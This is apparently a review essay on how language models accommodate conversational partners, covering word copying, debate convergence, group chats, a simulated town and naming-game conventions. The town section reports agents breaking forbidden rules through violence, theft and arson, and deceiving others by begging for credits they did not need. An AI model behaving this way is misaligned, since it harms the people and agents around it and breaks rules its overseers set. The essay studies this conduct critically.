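In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) put 16 models into existing human conversations to see how far they copy in practice. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes each. Each size came in a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had post-training. Each model read the first five turns of an everyday dialogue, film script or radio interview and then took over one speaker's part.

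Blevins and colleagues compared each model's reply with the turn before it on four features. They did the same for the human turn that the reply had replaced and for a random turn from another conversation. They tested 16 models on three sets of conversations, which gave 48 cases.

| Feature | Cases where models were closer to the previous turn than a random turn | Cases where they were closer than the human turn |
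|---|---|---|
| Length of the turn | 39 | 30 |
| Function words | 44 | 5 to 27, depending on the class |
| Repeated proper nouns | 48 | 17 |
| Few new words | 41 | 38 |

A random turn is usually about another subject, so a model's reply may resemble the previous turn more than a random turn does only because the model stayed on topic. The human turn is a fairer comparison, because the person was replying in the same conversation. Models often copied more than people did, especially by reusing the words of the previous turn.

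Instruction-tuned models generally copied less than pretrained ones, but they repeated proper nouns from the previous turn more than people did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining rewards a close fit to the context, while instruction tuning encourages the model to add something new.

Part of the apparent copying comes from how they measured it. For length and function words, they used a symmetric score, where *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns:

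similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

A model that rarely uses a class of words, such as quantifiers like "some", will match every turn that lacks them. In one dialogue, a customer says, "I will take ten." The original human reply offered to add "some baby's breath", while a pretrained Llama model asked, "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply counts as the closer match because neither it nor the customer's line contains a quantifier. But the largest pretrained Llama model underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the previous turn had one, so the closer match is not evidence of accommodation. The Twitter formula avoids this error by subtracting the speaker's usual rate.

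Long replies cause a similar problem. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday dialogues by breaking each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun. All 16 models reused rules from the previous turn more than rules from an unrelated one, and instruction tuning raised the odds of overlap with the previous turn by 56%. But instruction-tuned models also used more rules per reply, which makes overlap with any text more likely. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal numbers of rules, instruction tuning lowered the odds by about 40%. On a forum, a simple count of shared words or structures would therefore overstate imitation by model families that write longer posts, especially Claude, whose agents' posts on Moltbook were about twice as long as those of the GPT agent.

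Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. On most features, the reply was more like the turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken than those of the other speaker. People show the same pattern. An agent that keeps its own earlier posts in its session can match them in the same way, which probably helps it keep its family's style while it answers others.

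### People and ChatGPT

In a real chat, both sides can adapt. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the Twitter formula to conversations between people and ChatGPT, when it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. For nouns, Blevins used the 100 most frequent ones, where possible only those with a synonym, so that repeating the partner's noun was a choice. These are the English results, with two collections of human conversations for comparison:

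| Who is replying to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| A person to a person | 0.020 to 0.036 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as much as they matched its own, and their nouns three times as much. It matched wording more than its users did in all eight languages. Users matched ChatGPT's wording about as much as people match each other's.

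The noun figure probably overstates imitation. Someone who asks for a story about a dog will get a reply that mentions a dog, even if synonyms are available. An assistant also has to work on its user's text, for example by translating or correcting it, while the user doesn't have to do the same with the answer. The difference in function words may be partly due to length. ChatGPT's answers tend to be long and so contain most classes of function words, which makes *p* high and pushes the user's score towards zero. But that would not explain why ChatGPT also scores higher than people talking to people.

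A model can accommodate a user steadily, echoing something in every message it answers, without its sentences becoming more like the user's. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, divided conversations into eight phases and tracked how complex each side's sentences were, for example by the depth of their grammatical structure. In most of the human conversations, the gap between speakers narrowed. In conversations between people and models, it didn't narrow significantly on any single measure, although a statistic combining the measures did show a different kind of convergence. High accommodation scores on Moltbook would therefore not be enough to show that the model families are converging.

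### Family or training recipe?

Neither of those settings has a model on both sides. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave GPT-4o 17 personas, each with its own way of speaking, and paired them to discuss what makes a good day. They checked whether grammatical rules used in the second half of a conversation had appeared in the partner's first half. The odds were about 22% higher for the actual partner than for one from another conversation, and topic can't explain the difference because all the conversations had the same one. In human telephone calls, the odds were 26% higher. Ko and Geiping found something similar in longer conversations between other pairs of models, where word overlap between consecutive turns generally rose as the conversation went on. But because Kandra and colleagues used GPT-4o on both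 sides, their experiment could only show accommodation between personas.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, studied a setting much closer to a mixed forum. One model replied to a real Moltbook post, then a second model read both the post and the reply and wrote its own reply. They generated 940,000 such chains from 10,000 posts, using 11 models from four families. Every pairing received the same posts, so neither the topic nor an agent's choice of thread can explain a difference between partners.

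They then ran 1.6 million chains with four models built on the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The models differed in their post-training recipe, which covers the training method, the data and the output format. One was Meta's own version, two were versions of Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fourth was R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step like its larger model R1. The table gives the share of second replies whose last paragraph contained a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "might".

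| Second reply by | After Meta's version | After Tülu (DPO) | After Tülu (RLVR) | After R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 40% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Tülu (DPO) | 28% | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| Tülu (RLVR) | 29% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| R1-Distill | 20% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself and in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model, a shift of 18 percentage points. By comparison, the largest gap in hedging among four models of similar size from different families was 7.5 points. The shift was still 15 points when every model had the role of a "thoughtful skeptic".

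This is good evidence that the partner's text changes the reply, but the change doesn't look like plain imitation. Counting its visible reasoning, R1-Distill hedged in 93% of its replies, far more than the other three. If models just copied hedging, all of them should have hedged most after R1-Distill, but both Tülu models hedged most after Meta's version. R1-Distill may continue its own style of reasoning when that style appears in the prompt. Replies also stopped at 300 tokens, so some of R1-Distill's "last paragraphs" may be unfinished reasoning. The word list agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments of hedging in the same replies (Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

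Zhang and colleagues conclude that recipe predicts behaviour better than family does, but that depends on how family is defined. They treat all four Llama-based models as one family, although three different developers did the post-training. If a family is one developer's line of models, the 18-point shift is a difference between the effects of two families, DeepSeek's and the Allen Institute's, that share a base. The two Tülu models are the only pair with the same developer, and their hedging rates never differed by more than 2 points after the same partner. So the result is evidence against grouping models by their base, but much weaker evidence against grouping them by developer.

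Still, a developer can train its models in quite different ways. In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3-mini differed in hedging by 6 to 7 points when replying to the same partner, nearly as much as the largest gap between families. Turning on extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its hedging by less than 3 points, which could be chance. Much of the broader evidence for differences within a family also depends on reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues compared how much groups of three models differed in their use of hedges and other conversational cues. Three Llama-based models differed 7.5 times as much as three models from different families, but only if R1-Distill was one of them. With a second Tülu model in its place, they differed about a sixth as much as the mixed-family group.

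Researchers can still group agents by model family on a forum like Moltbook, where the main families each come from one developer, as long as they also record each agent's exact version and reasoning setting.

### Borrowed formats

Models can also adopt a partner's way of organising a task. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models solve mazes. Each model saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. They were given no notation for describing squares, so they had to settle on one.

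OpenAI's o3 usually did this well. In its opening message to a copy of itself, it set out a coordinate system, asked for the missing squares and fixed the starting point. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini only explained what the symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini opened the conversation, o3 partly imitated its format. It still proposed coordinates, but planned only the next steps instead of trying to establish the whole map. The pair scored 0.77 on average when o3 went first and 0.62 when it went second, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. GPT-4.1 mini also adopted conventions that o3 had introduced.

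Davidson and colleagues then swapped models partway through. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result, even when another copy of GPT-4.1 mini then took over. The longer two weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less o3 helped. The researchers think this is likely due to imitation, but their evidence is thin because they give sample dialogues without counting how often imitation happened. o3 may also help less when it joins late because the first two models have already made bad moves.

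Both models come from OpenAI, so the example shows a format passing between models of different strength within one family. Pairs also do worse on the task if they fail to agree on a notation. An agent on Moltbook can reply in any format without penalty, so it has less reason to give up its own.

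## When different families talk at length, which one moves?

Over a long exchange, small changes such as picking up a partner's phrase could add up until two models write alike, or one model could lose its habits while the other keeps its own. Ko and Geiping ran debates long enough for either to happen, with self-play as the baseline.

### Twenty turns on twenty topics

Each debate lasted 20 turns. The topics came from ProCon.org and included the death penalty, zoos, school uniforms and New Year's resolutions. The system prompt placed each agent in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and told it which side it believed. In the debate on tuition-free college, for example, the prompt told the supporter that free tuition could reduce student debt, and told the opponent that it would cost taxpayers billions. Each debate started with a neutral opening message.

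In self-play, one model took both roles, while in mixed-play two models took one role each, with the same instructions and opening. The mixed debates involved Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 from xAI, Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for 10 turns, because of the cost.

Ko and Geiping turned every post into an embedding of 384 numbers. Two posts about zoos lie close together whoever writes them, so they subtracted the average embedding of all posts on the same topic:

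*x* = *e* − (average *e* for that topic)

Centring the embeddings leaves the distance between two posts on the same topic unchanged, but makes it possible to compare a post about zoos with one about taxes. A model's endpoint is the centred embedding of its last post in a debate.

### Each model has its own way of finishing

In self-play, all the models started in about the same place because they were answering the same opening message, but each then tended towards its own region. In the sample debates, Claude Haiku ended up discussing the conversation instead of the topic ("I need to gently interrupt this pattern"). Nemotron repeated emphatic slogans word for word. GPT-4o mini exchanged compliments with itself, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing the same bland sentence about responsible students.

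These regions don't seem to come from the debate format, because the models still separated when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant". Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds produced similar regions, and a different embedding model gave the same broad arrangement.

But the regions are less distinct than the paper's main statistic suggests. Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat any value above one as a sign of separation. A little algebra shows that the score can't fall below one:

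score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between the two centres) / own spread

Two models with identical regions would score 2. The silhouette score is a better guide. It compares each endpoint's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional projection, Ko and Geiping got 0.066 when they grouped the endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. So the last posts cluster more by model than by topic, but the models' regions are broad and overlap.

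### How to measure who moved

Call the models A and B. Let *s*_A be the point where A ends in self-play and *m*_A the point where it ends after debating B on the same topic, with *s*_B and *m*_B defined the same way for B. Ko and Geiping use four measures.

Partnerward pull is how far A moves from its own self-play endpoint towards B's, as a share of the distance between them:

*α*_A = (*m*_A − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|²

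Off-axis drift is how far A moves sideways, away from the line between the two self-play endpoints, on the same scale:

*δ*_A = |(*m*_A − *s*_A) − *α*_A(*s*_B − *s*_A)| / |*s*_B − *s*_A|

Pair contraction is the share of the original distance that disappears:

*C* = 1 − |*m*_A − *m*_B| / |*s*_A − *s*_B|

A's dominance over B is *α*_B − *α*_A, the difference between the two pulls. It is positive if B moves further towards A than A moves towards B.

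An invented example in two dimensions shows how they fit together:

| | Self-play endpoint | Mixed-play endpoint | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model B | (10, 0) | (6, 4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The models start 10 apart and end 4 apart horizontally and 3 apart vertically. The final distance is 5, so the contraction is 50%. The dominance of A over B is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The two pulls add up to 0.6 and would have closed 60% of the distance by themselves, but B drifted further vertically than A, which reduced the contraction to 50%.

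### Claude Haiku moved least

Ko and Geiping's averages for each model, over all its debates with other models, were:

| Model | Partnerward pull | 95% interval | Off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.586 to 0.742 | 0.788 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.554 to 0.623 | 0.871 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.491 to 0.586 | 0.869 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.484 to 0.551 | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.402 to 0.483 | 0.773 |
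| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.326 to 0.388 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.235 to 0.298 | 0.734 |

Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners, and all five moved further towards it than it moved towards them. Its dominance was about 0.5 over Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, and 0.26 over Grok. Its dominance over Qwen was only 0.04, which could be chance.

GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its only reported partner was GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI, so its score of 0.665 doesn't measure how easily it moves towards another family. That pair closed 68.0% of the distance between them, more than any other pair. Among pairs from different developers, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash closed the most distance (52.7%), while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play (−1.3%).

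The pull has a flaw that affects this ranking: it tends to be positive even if contact changes nothing, because a model's last post varies from one debate to the next. Suppose Grok ignores its partner, so its mixed-play and self-play endpoints differ only because of this variation. If those two endpoints and the partner's self-play endpoint are all equally far apart, the pull is 0.5 and the off-axis drift is √3/2, or about 0.87. Grok's actual averages were 0.517 and 0.888, and none of its pairs closed more than 12% of the distance, so its pull is weak evidence that it moved at all. Ko and Geiping estimated that ordinary variation between topics produces 0.752 of the observed 0.817 off-axis drift, but they made no such correction for the pull.

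This flaw makes models with variable endpoints look easier to move. GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron had the most variable self-play endpoints of the seven, so their high pulls may be partly an artefact. But the flaw can't explain why Claude Haiku moved less than Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. Haiku's endpoints varied more than theirs, so chance alone should have made Haiku look like the one that moved. Haiku's pairs with these two models also closed about a third of the distance. So there is fairly good evidence that Haiku drew both models towards it.

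The ranking of the other models is less certain because it depends on how the results are averaged. Ko and Geiping compared endpoints topic by topic, which makes sense because models influence each other within a debate. When they instead averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, the mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 comparisons.

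Contraction doesn't share the pull's flaw, since it would average about zero if contact had no effect. But it probably overstates how much the models' styles converged, because the two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. If two agents spend the second half of a debate discussing phones in classroom emergencies, their last posts will share that topic even if neither agent has changed how it writes.

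### What the partner picks up

To find out which traits shifted, Ko and Geiping had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary, or remarks about the conversation itself. They measured how much each model's partners changed from their own self-play. Agreement is scored from −1 to 1, and the other two from 0 to 1.

| Model the partner is talking to | Change in partner's meta-commentary | Change in partner's flattery | Change in partner's agreement |
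|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.151 | −0.040 | −0.076 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.021 | +0.116 | +0.039 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.003 | +0.097 | −0.109 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.002 | +0.080 | +0.060 |
| Grok 4.1 | +0.025 | −0.041 | −0.278 |
| Nemotron | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.167 |

Models mostly passed on traits they already had. Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for meta-commentary in self-play, and the next highest model, Qwen, scored 0.116. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini Flash Lite called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini thanked and praised each other until almost no argument was left.

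The subject of the exchange may explain part of this, since an agent can hardly answer a question about the state of the conversation without discussing it. Formatting is better evidence of imitation because the content doesn't require it. In some pairs, Haiku's partners used more boldface, referred more often to being an AI, and wrote more closing lines than they did in self-play. Haiku was not always the source, since Gemini expressed more appreciation when it debated Qwen.

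The comparison with self-play is essential because the debates overall grew friendlier over time. Average agreement rose from 0.279 in the first turns to 0.688 in the last, and rebuttals fell by more than half.

Word overlap between consecutive turns rose more for some models than for others. Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Claude and Grok. Similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell over the same turns, so the models were reusing words without necessarily repeating the same points.

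None of this shows whether a habit lasts. Ko and Geiping didn't pair a model with a new partner after the debate, so the changes may be accommodation that disappears when the conversation ends.

### Positions followed no common pattern

After every turn, each agent rated six statements about its topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the whole conversation so far in its prompt. One statement was "I support tuition-free public college."

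When models talked to copies of themselves without assigned sides, the families settled at different levels of support. Grok stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. In the mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they started on. GPT sometimes started as an opponent and became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

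Grok is the clearest case of a model adopting the other side's style but not its stance. Its posts became more similar to the other side's, as measured by embeddings, but its stated position did not change. For Gemini and GPT, posts became more alike as positions softened.

The softening is also hard to interpret because the researchers assigned the agents their starting positions. A model that opposes free college only because its prompt says so may drift back to its usual opinion during the debate, which would look like persuasion even if the other side's arguments had no effect. A larger shift in mixed pairs than in self-play debates with the same roles would be evidence of influence, but the results for mixed pairs don't separate persuasion from drift. Agents on Moltbook usually have no assigned side, although a persona file can supply one. The debates also covered public policy and everyday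 life, so they don't show how models influence each other on questions about themselves.

### Open-ended talk and newer models

Most of the models in these debates were cheap or small versions, and all were older than the strongest models of late 2026. Studies with newer models support the finding that each model has its own endpoint, but they include no mixed pairs, so they can't show which model moves.

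In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, talk freely with copies of itself for 60 messages, with no assigned topic or sides. Using Ko and Geiping's embedding method, they again found that the conversations' endpoints clustered by model, with some overlap. But four of the seven models, from four different developers, drifted into the same meditative, spiritual way of writing. No model had talked to another family, so a shared forum full of such posts would not by itself be evidence of contact between families. The models also answered a survey about the nature of the world differently after these conversations, so stated beliefs can change during a long conversation without another family's influence.

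Conversations can also narrow without such influence. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents for up to 1,000 rounds, using models that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but what they wrote stayed within a small range of meaning. On average, the cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192. Mixing families in a group did not reliably widen the range. A single model that read only its own earlier output behaved much as the groups did, moving away from its starting point at first and then slowing down.

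*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares groups of agents with matched solo runs, in which the agents had no contact. By the tenth round, the variance of opinions had fallen by 44% in the solo runs and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on who could talk to whom. So at least half of the fall in the groups would have happened without any discussion. Both studies measure the diversity of the whole group, not the gap between families.

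### In groups, different models take different roles

A forum thread usually has more than two participants. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) put seven models in a group chat and gave them a project to plan, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Three of the models were from Meta, two from OpenAI, one from Moonshot and one from Alibaba. The study also included a discontinued DeepSeek model that returned only error messages, to show how the group would cope. The system prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, listed the names of the others, and assigned no roles.

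The full study had 208 runs and 13,786 messages. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each message for five kinds of behaviour, and a label counted only if both gave it:

- assigning a task to another agent by name
- agreeing with another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies
- commenting on the conversation
- writing a short message with no real content

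Each agent's profile is the list of how often it did each of these, and El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity. For example, suppose one agent assigns tasks in 30% of its messages and names technologies in 10%, while another does the reverse. With only these two behaviours, their similarity is (0.03 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.6. The averages were:

| Group | Similarity between agents' profiles |
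|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Different models, no system prompt | 0.89 |

Agents in mixed groups behaved less alike than copies of one model did. El Kandoussi argues that interaction produces these differences, because only 4.2% of messages written in isolation showed any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the group. Some of this drop follows from how the behaviours are defined, since an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or give tasks to. But naming technologies doesn't require a partner, and it also fell, from 39% of messages to 4%, which is better evidence that being in a group changes what models write.

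It is still unclear whether contact with other families drives the models apart, because each model may keep the same habits in any group, including a group of its own copies. Testing this would require running seven uniform groups, one for each model, and comparing each model's profile there with its profile in the mixed group. El Kandoussi ran only the uniform Llama group, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.85 shows that different models behave differently, but not that they influenced each other.

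The effect of names is easier to interpret, because the models and the task stayed the same. When agents saw names such as "GPT-OSS 120B" instead of "Agent-B", they all wrote more about technology, agreed with each other less often, and assigned fewer tasks. They became more similar without any model leading the change or any family adopting another's habits, since every agent was responding to the same change in its prompt. Displaying each agent's model next to its posts on a forum might have a similar effect.

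These results don't contradict the finding that models draw together in pairs, because the two studies measure different things. Take these invented messages:

- "Agent-C, please finish the payment page by Friday."
- "Agreed, Agent-A, I'll finish the payment page by Friday."

They share most of their words and would lie close together as embeddings, but one assigns a task and the other accepts it. Agents can adopt the same vocabulary and format while dividing up the work. Group size may also matter, because an agent in a debate reads messages from only one partner, while an agent in a group of seven reads several competing styles. Even in pairs, about three quarters of the distance between models remained on average, which leaves plenty of room for them to behave differently.

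The project probably encouraged a division of labour, since a group with one plan doesn't need seven members assigning tasks. A discussion about consciousness has fewer obvious jobs to share out. Claude and Gemini served only as judges, so the study also provides little evidence about two of the main families on a forum like Moltbook.

### A town with four families

Debates and project chats end within hours, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, write blogs, vote on laws and trade the credits they needed to stay alive. They kept memories and diaries between turns. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings, although the town's rules forbade it.

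There were five towns with ten agents each. Four of the towns used a single model throughout, and the fifth had two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The ten characters and their roles were the same everywhere. The table gives the share of agents' actions that were violence, theft or arson:

| Model | Single-family town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
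| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok changed most, from nearly Gemini's level to nearly GPT's. Akkil and colleagues suggest that its more peaceful neighbours restrained it. They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Gemini and Claude remained far apart after living in the same town.

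Grok's change could also come from the roles its agents played. Grok agents played all ten characters in the Grok town, but only a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues reply that model matters more than role, because the same risk-researcher character broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions as a Grok agent in the Grok town and 0.07% as a Claude agent in the mixed town. That is good evidence that Grok and Claude differ, but not that Grok's neighbours changed its behaviour. Testing that would require comparing the same three characters, played by Grok, in both towns. The Grok town's rate also comes from a short and unusually violent period, since all its agents were dead within about four days and each attack may have provoked others.

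Emergence AI, which built the towns, draws a stronger conclusion about Claude in *Emergence World*. The paper describes peaceful Claude agents that adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from others. The paper's counts only weakly support this. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the risk researcher, which was instructed in its role description to take risks that others avoid.

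Deception changed in the opposite direction. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against their credit records and confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude town, mostly agents that begged for credits while they still had some. At the same rate per agent, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four cases. They produced none, while Gemini agents produced 10 of the 12 cases confirmed there. The same evidence could therefore suggest that mixed company made Claude more honest, but the numbers are too small to support either conclusion.

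A family's average can also depend on one or two agents. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed three. With so few agents per family, assigning the characters to different models might have changed the results throughout the table.

The agents didn't all come to behave alike, either. On day 12, one Claude agent published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour that cited the other Claude agent's earlier work and listed predictions to check later. Akkil and colleagues see this as a small research programme that the pair organised themselves amid the violence. The mixed town also disagreed more about its laws than the Claude town did. Roughly 55% of its votes supported proposals, compared with 98% in the Claude town, though the published totals don't show how each family voted.

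Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times and report one representative run of each. They say the overall character of each town was consistent across runs but the numbers varied. Each run, like a whole forum, counts as one observation. One run of each town is enough to show that a model can behave differently beside other families than among copies of itself, but not whether the fall in Grok's rate from 4.6% to 0.4% is larger than the difference between two runs of the same town. Researchers could find out by running each town many times and rotating the characters among the models.

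## Do words coined by one agent spread to others?

A coinage is a new word or phrase, or an old one given a new local meaning, that one agent uses first. Researchers can trace a coinage more easily than a change in a model family's average style, because they can look for its first use and see which agents used it afterwards. But agents' own coinages often consist of ordinary English, unlike the invented words that researchers plant, so two agents could come up with the same one independently.

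### The naming game

A group can settle on a common word without a leader or a vote. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, showed how this can happen in a simulation called the naming game. Its agents are simple programs, not language models. Each has an inventory of the words it knows for an object, and every inventory starts empty. A round has four steps:

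1. The simulation picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty, and sends it to the hearer.
3. If the hearer already has the word, the round is a success, and both agents delete all their other words for the object.
4. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the round is a failure, and the hearer adds it.

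Suppose agents A, B and C need a name for the pause between two sessions:

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A's inventory | B's inventory | C's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | lull (invented) | Failure | lull | lull | empty |
| 2 | C to B | dusk (invented) | Failure | lull | lull, dusk | dusk |
| 3 | B to A | dusk | Failure | lull, dusk | lull, dusk | dusk |
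| 4 | A to B | lull | Success | lull | lull | dusk |
| 5 | A to C | lull | Failure | lull | lull | dusk, lull |
| 6 | B to C | lull | Success | lull | lull | lull |

After round 3, all three agents had "dusk" and only two had "lull". "Lull" still won, because A happened to pick it in round 4.

Under these rules, a group is certain to agree eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which leaves each hearer with only that word. This takes 2(*N* − 1) rounds for *N* agents, or four rounds for three agents. If the chance of such a sequence is at least *p*, the chance that the group still disagrees after *k* stretches of that length is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

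The proof doesn't cover how long agreement takes, so Baronchelli and colleagues measured it in simulations. With 1,000 agents, the number of competing words rose to about 500 while nearly every round failed. Their formula for this stage gives a success rate of 3*t*/*N*² after *t* rounds, or about 6% after 20,000 rounds, when the average agent has played 40 times. Agreement then comes suddenly, because each success deletes competing words and makes the next success more likely. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), so a population four times as large needs about eight times as many rounds, or twice as many per agent. The length of the final shift to one word grows only as *N*^(5/4), so in a larger population the shift takes up a smaller share of the process and looks more abrupt.

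Two of the game's assumptions don't hold on a forum. No rule makes an agent on Moltbook drop a word after someone else uses a different one, and language models are biased toward some words over others.

### Language models in the same game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a version of the game. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in a new random order every time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but didn't mention a wider population, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but none to seek a common convention.

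Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still each agreed on a single letter by the fifteenth population-wide round, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations also reached agreement with 200 agents and with all 26 letters.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, whereas neutral models would have settled on each about equally often. The letters that won most often differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on "A", because a single agent with no history already preferred it. Two such populations would reach the same convention without any contact, and an observer could easily conclude that one had copied the other.

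A population can also favour a letter that its members don't favour individually. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M started with M 50.8% of the time, which is within chance of an even split. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to mixed results:

| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
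| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would have switched to its partner's latest letter equally often in both. Because the agents switched to M more readily, M began to match more often, which made it even more common.

A researcher who built the no-contact baseline by asking each model for a single answer would find no preference for M, and might then credit M's success to whichever agent used it first. Single-family populations would reveal the bias, which is another reason to prefer own-family feeds to isolated prompts as a control. These populations should also be the same size as the mixed ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied populations that differed only in their number of agents. According to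 a summary by NERDS, a Copenhagen research group, group size could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the preference that single agents had.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention is once everyone uses it. They added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The whole population switched if this minority was large enough, and stayed mixed otherwise.

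The share of committed agents needed to overturn a letter varied widely between models. A single agent, about 2%, was enough in one Llama 3 population of 48, while Llama 2 populations could need up to 67%, or 16 agents out of 24. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. A letter that the model's populations tended to favour was harder to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even with no committed agents present.

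The Llama 3 agents could see only their last three interactions, while the Llama 2 agents could see their last five, so the two extremes are not a fair comparison between models. The shorter memory probably made the Llama 3 agents easier to shift, because fewer meetings with committed agents were enough to fill it.

Every population in the study ran on a single model, and Ashery and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work. Different models favour different letters, so two families in one population might push it towards different choices. A family that rarely changed its letter after a mismatch would act much like a committed minority, even without instructions to do so. This is only a prediction from single-model results. The models in the study also lacked the long persona files and varied topics that shape what agents write on Moltbook.

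### Coinages that nobody asked for

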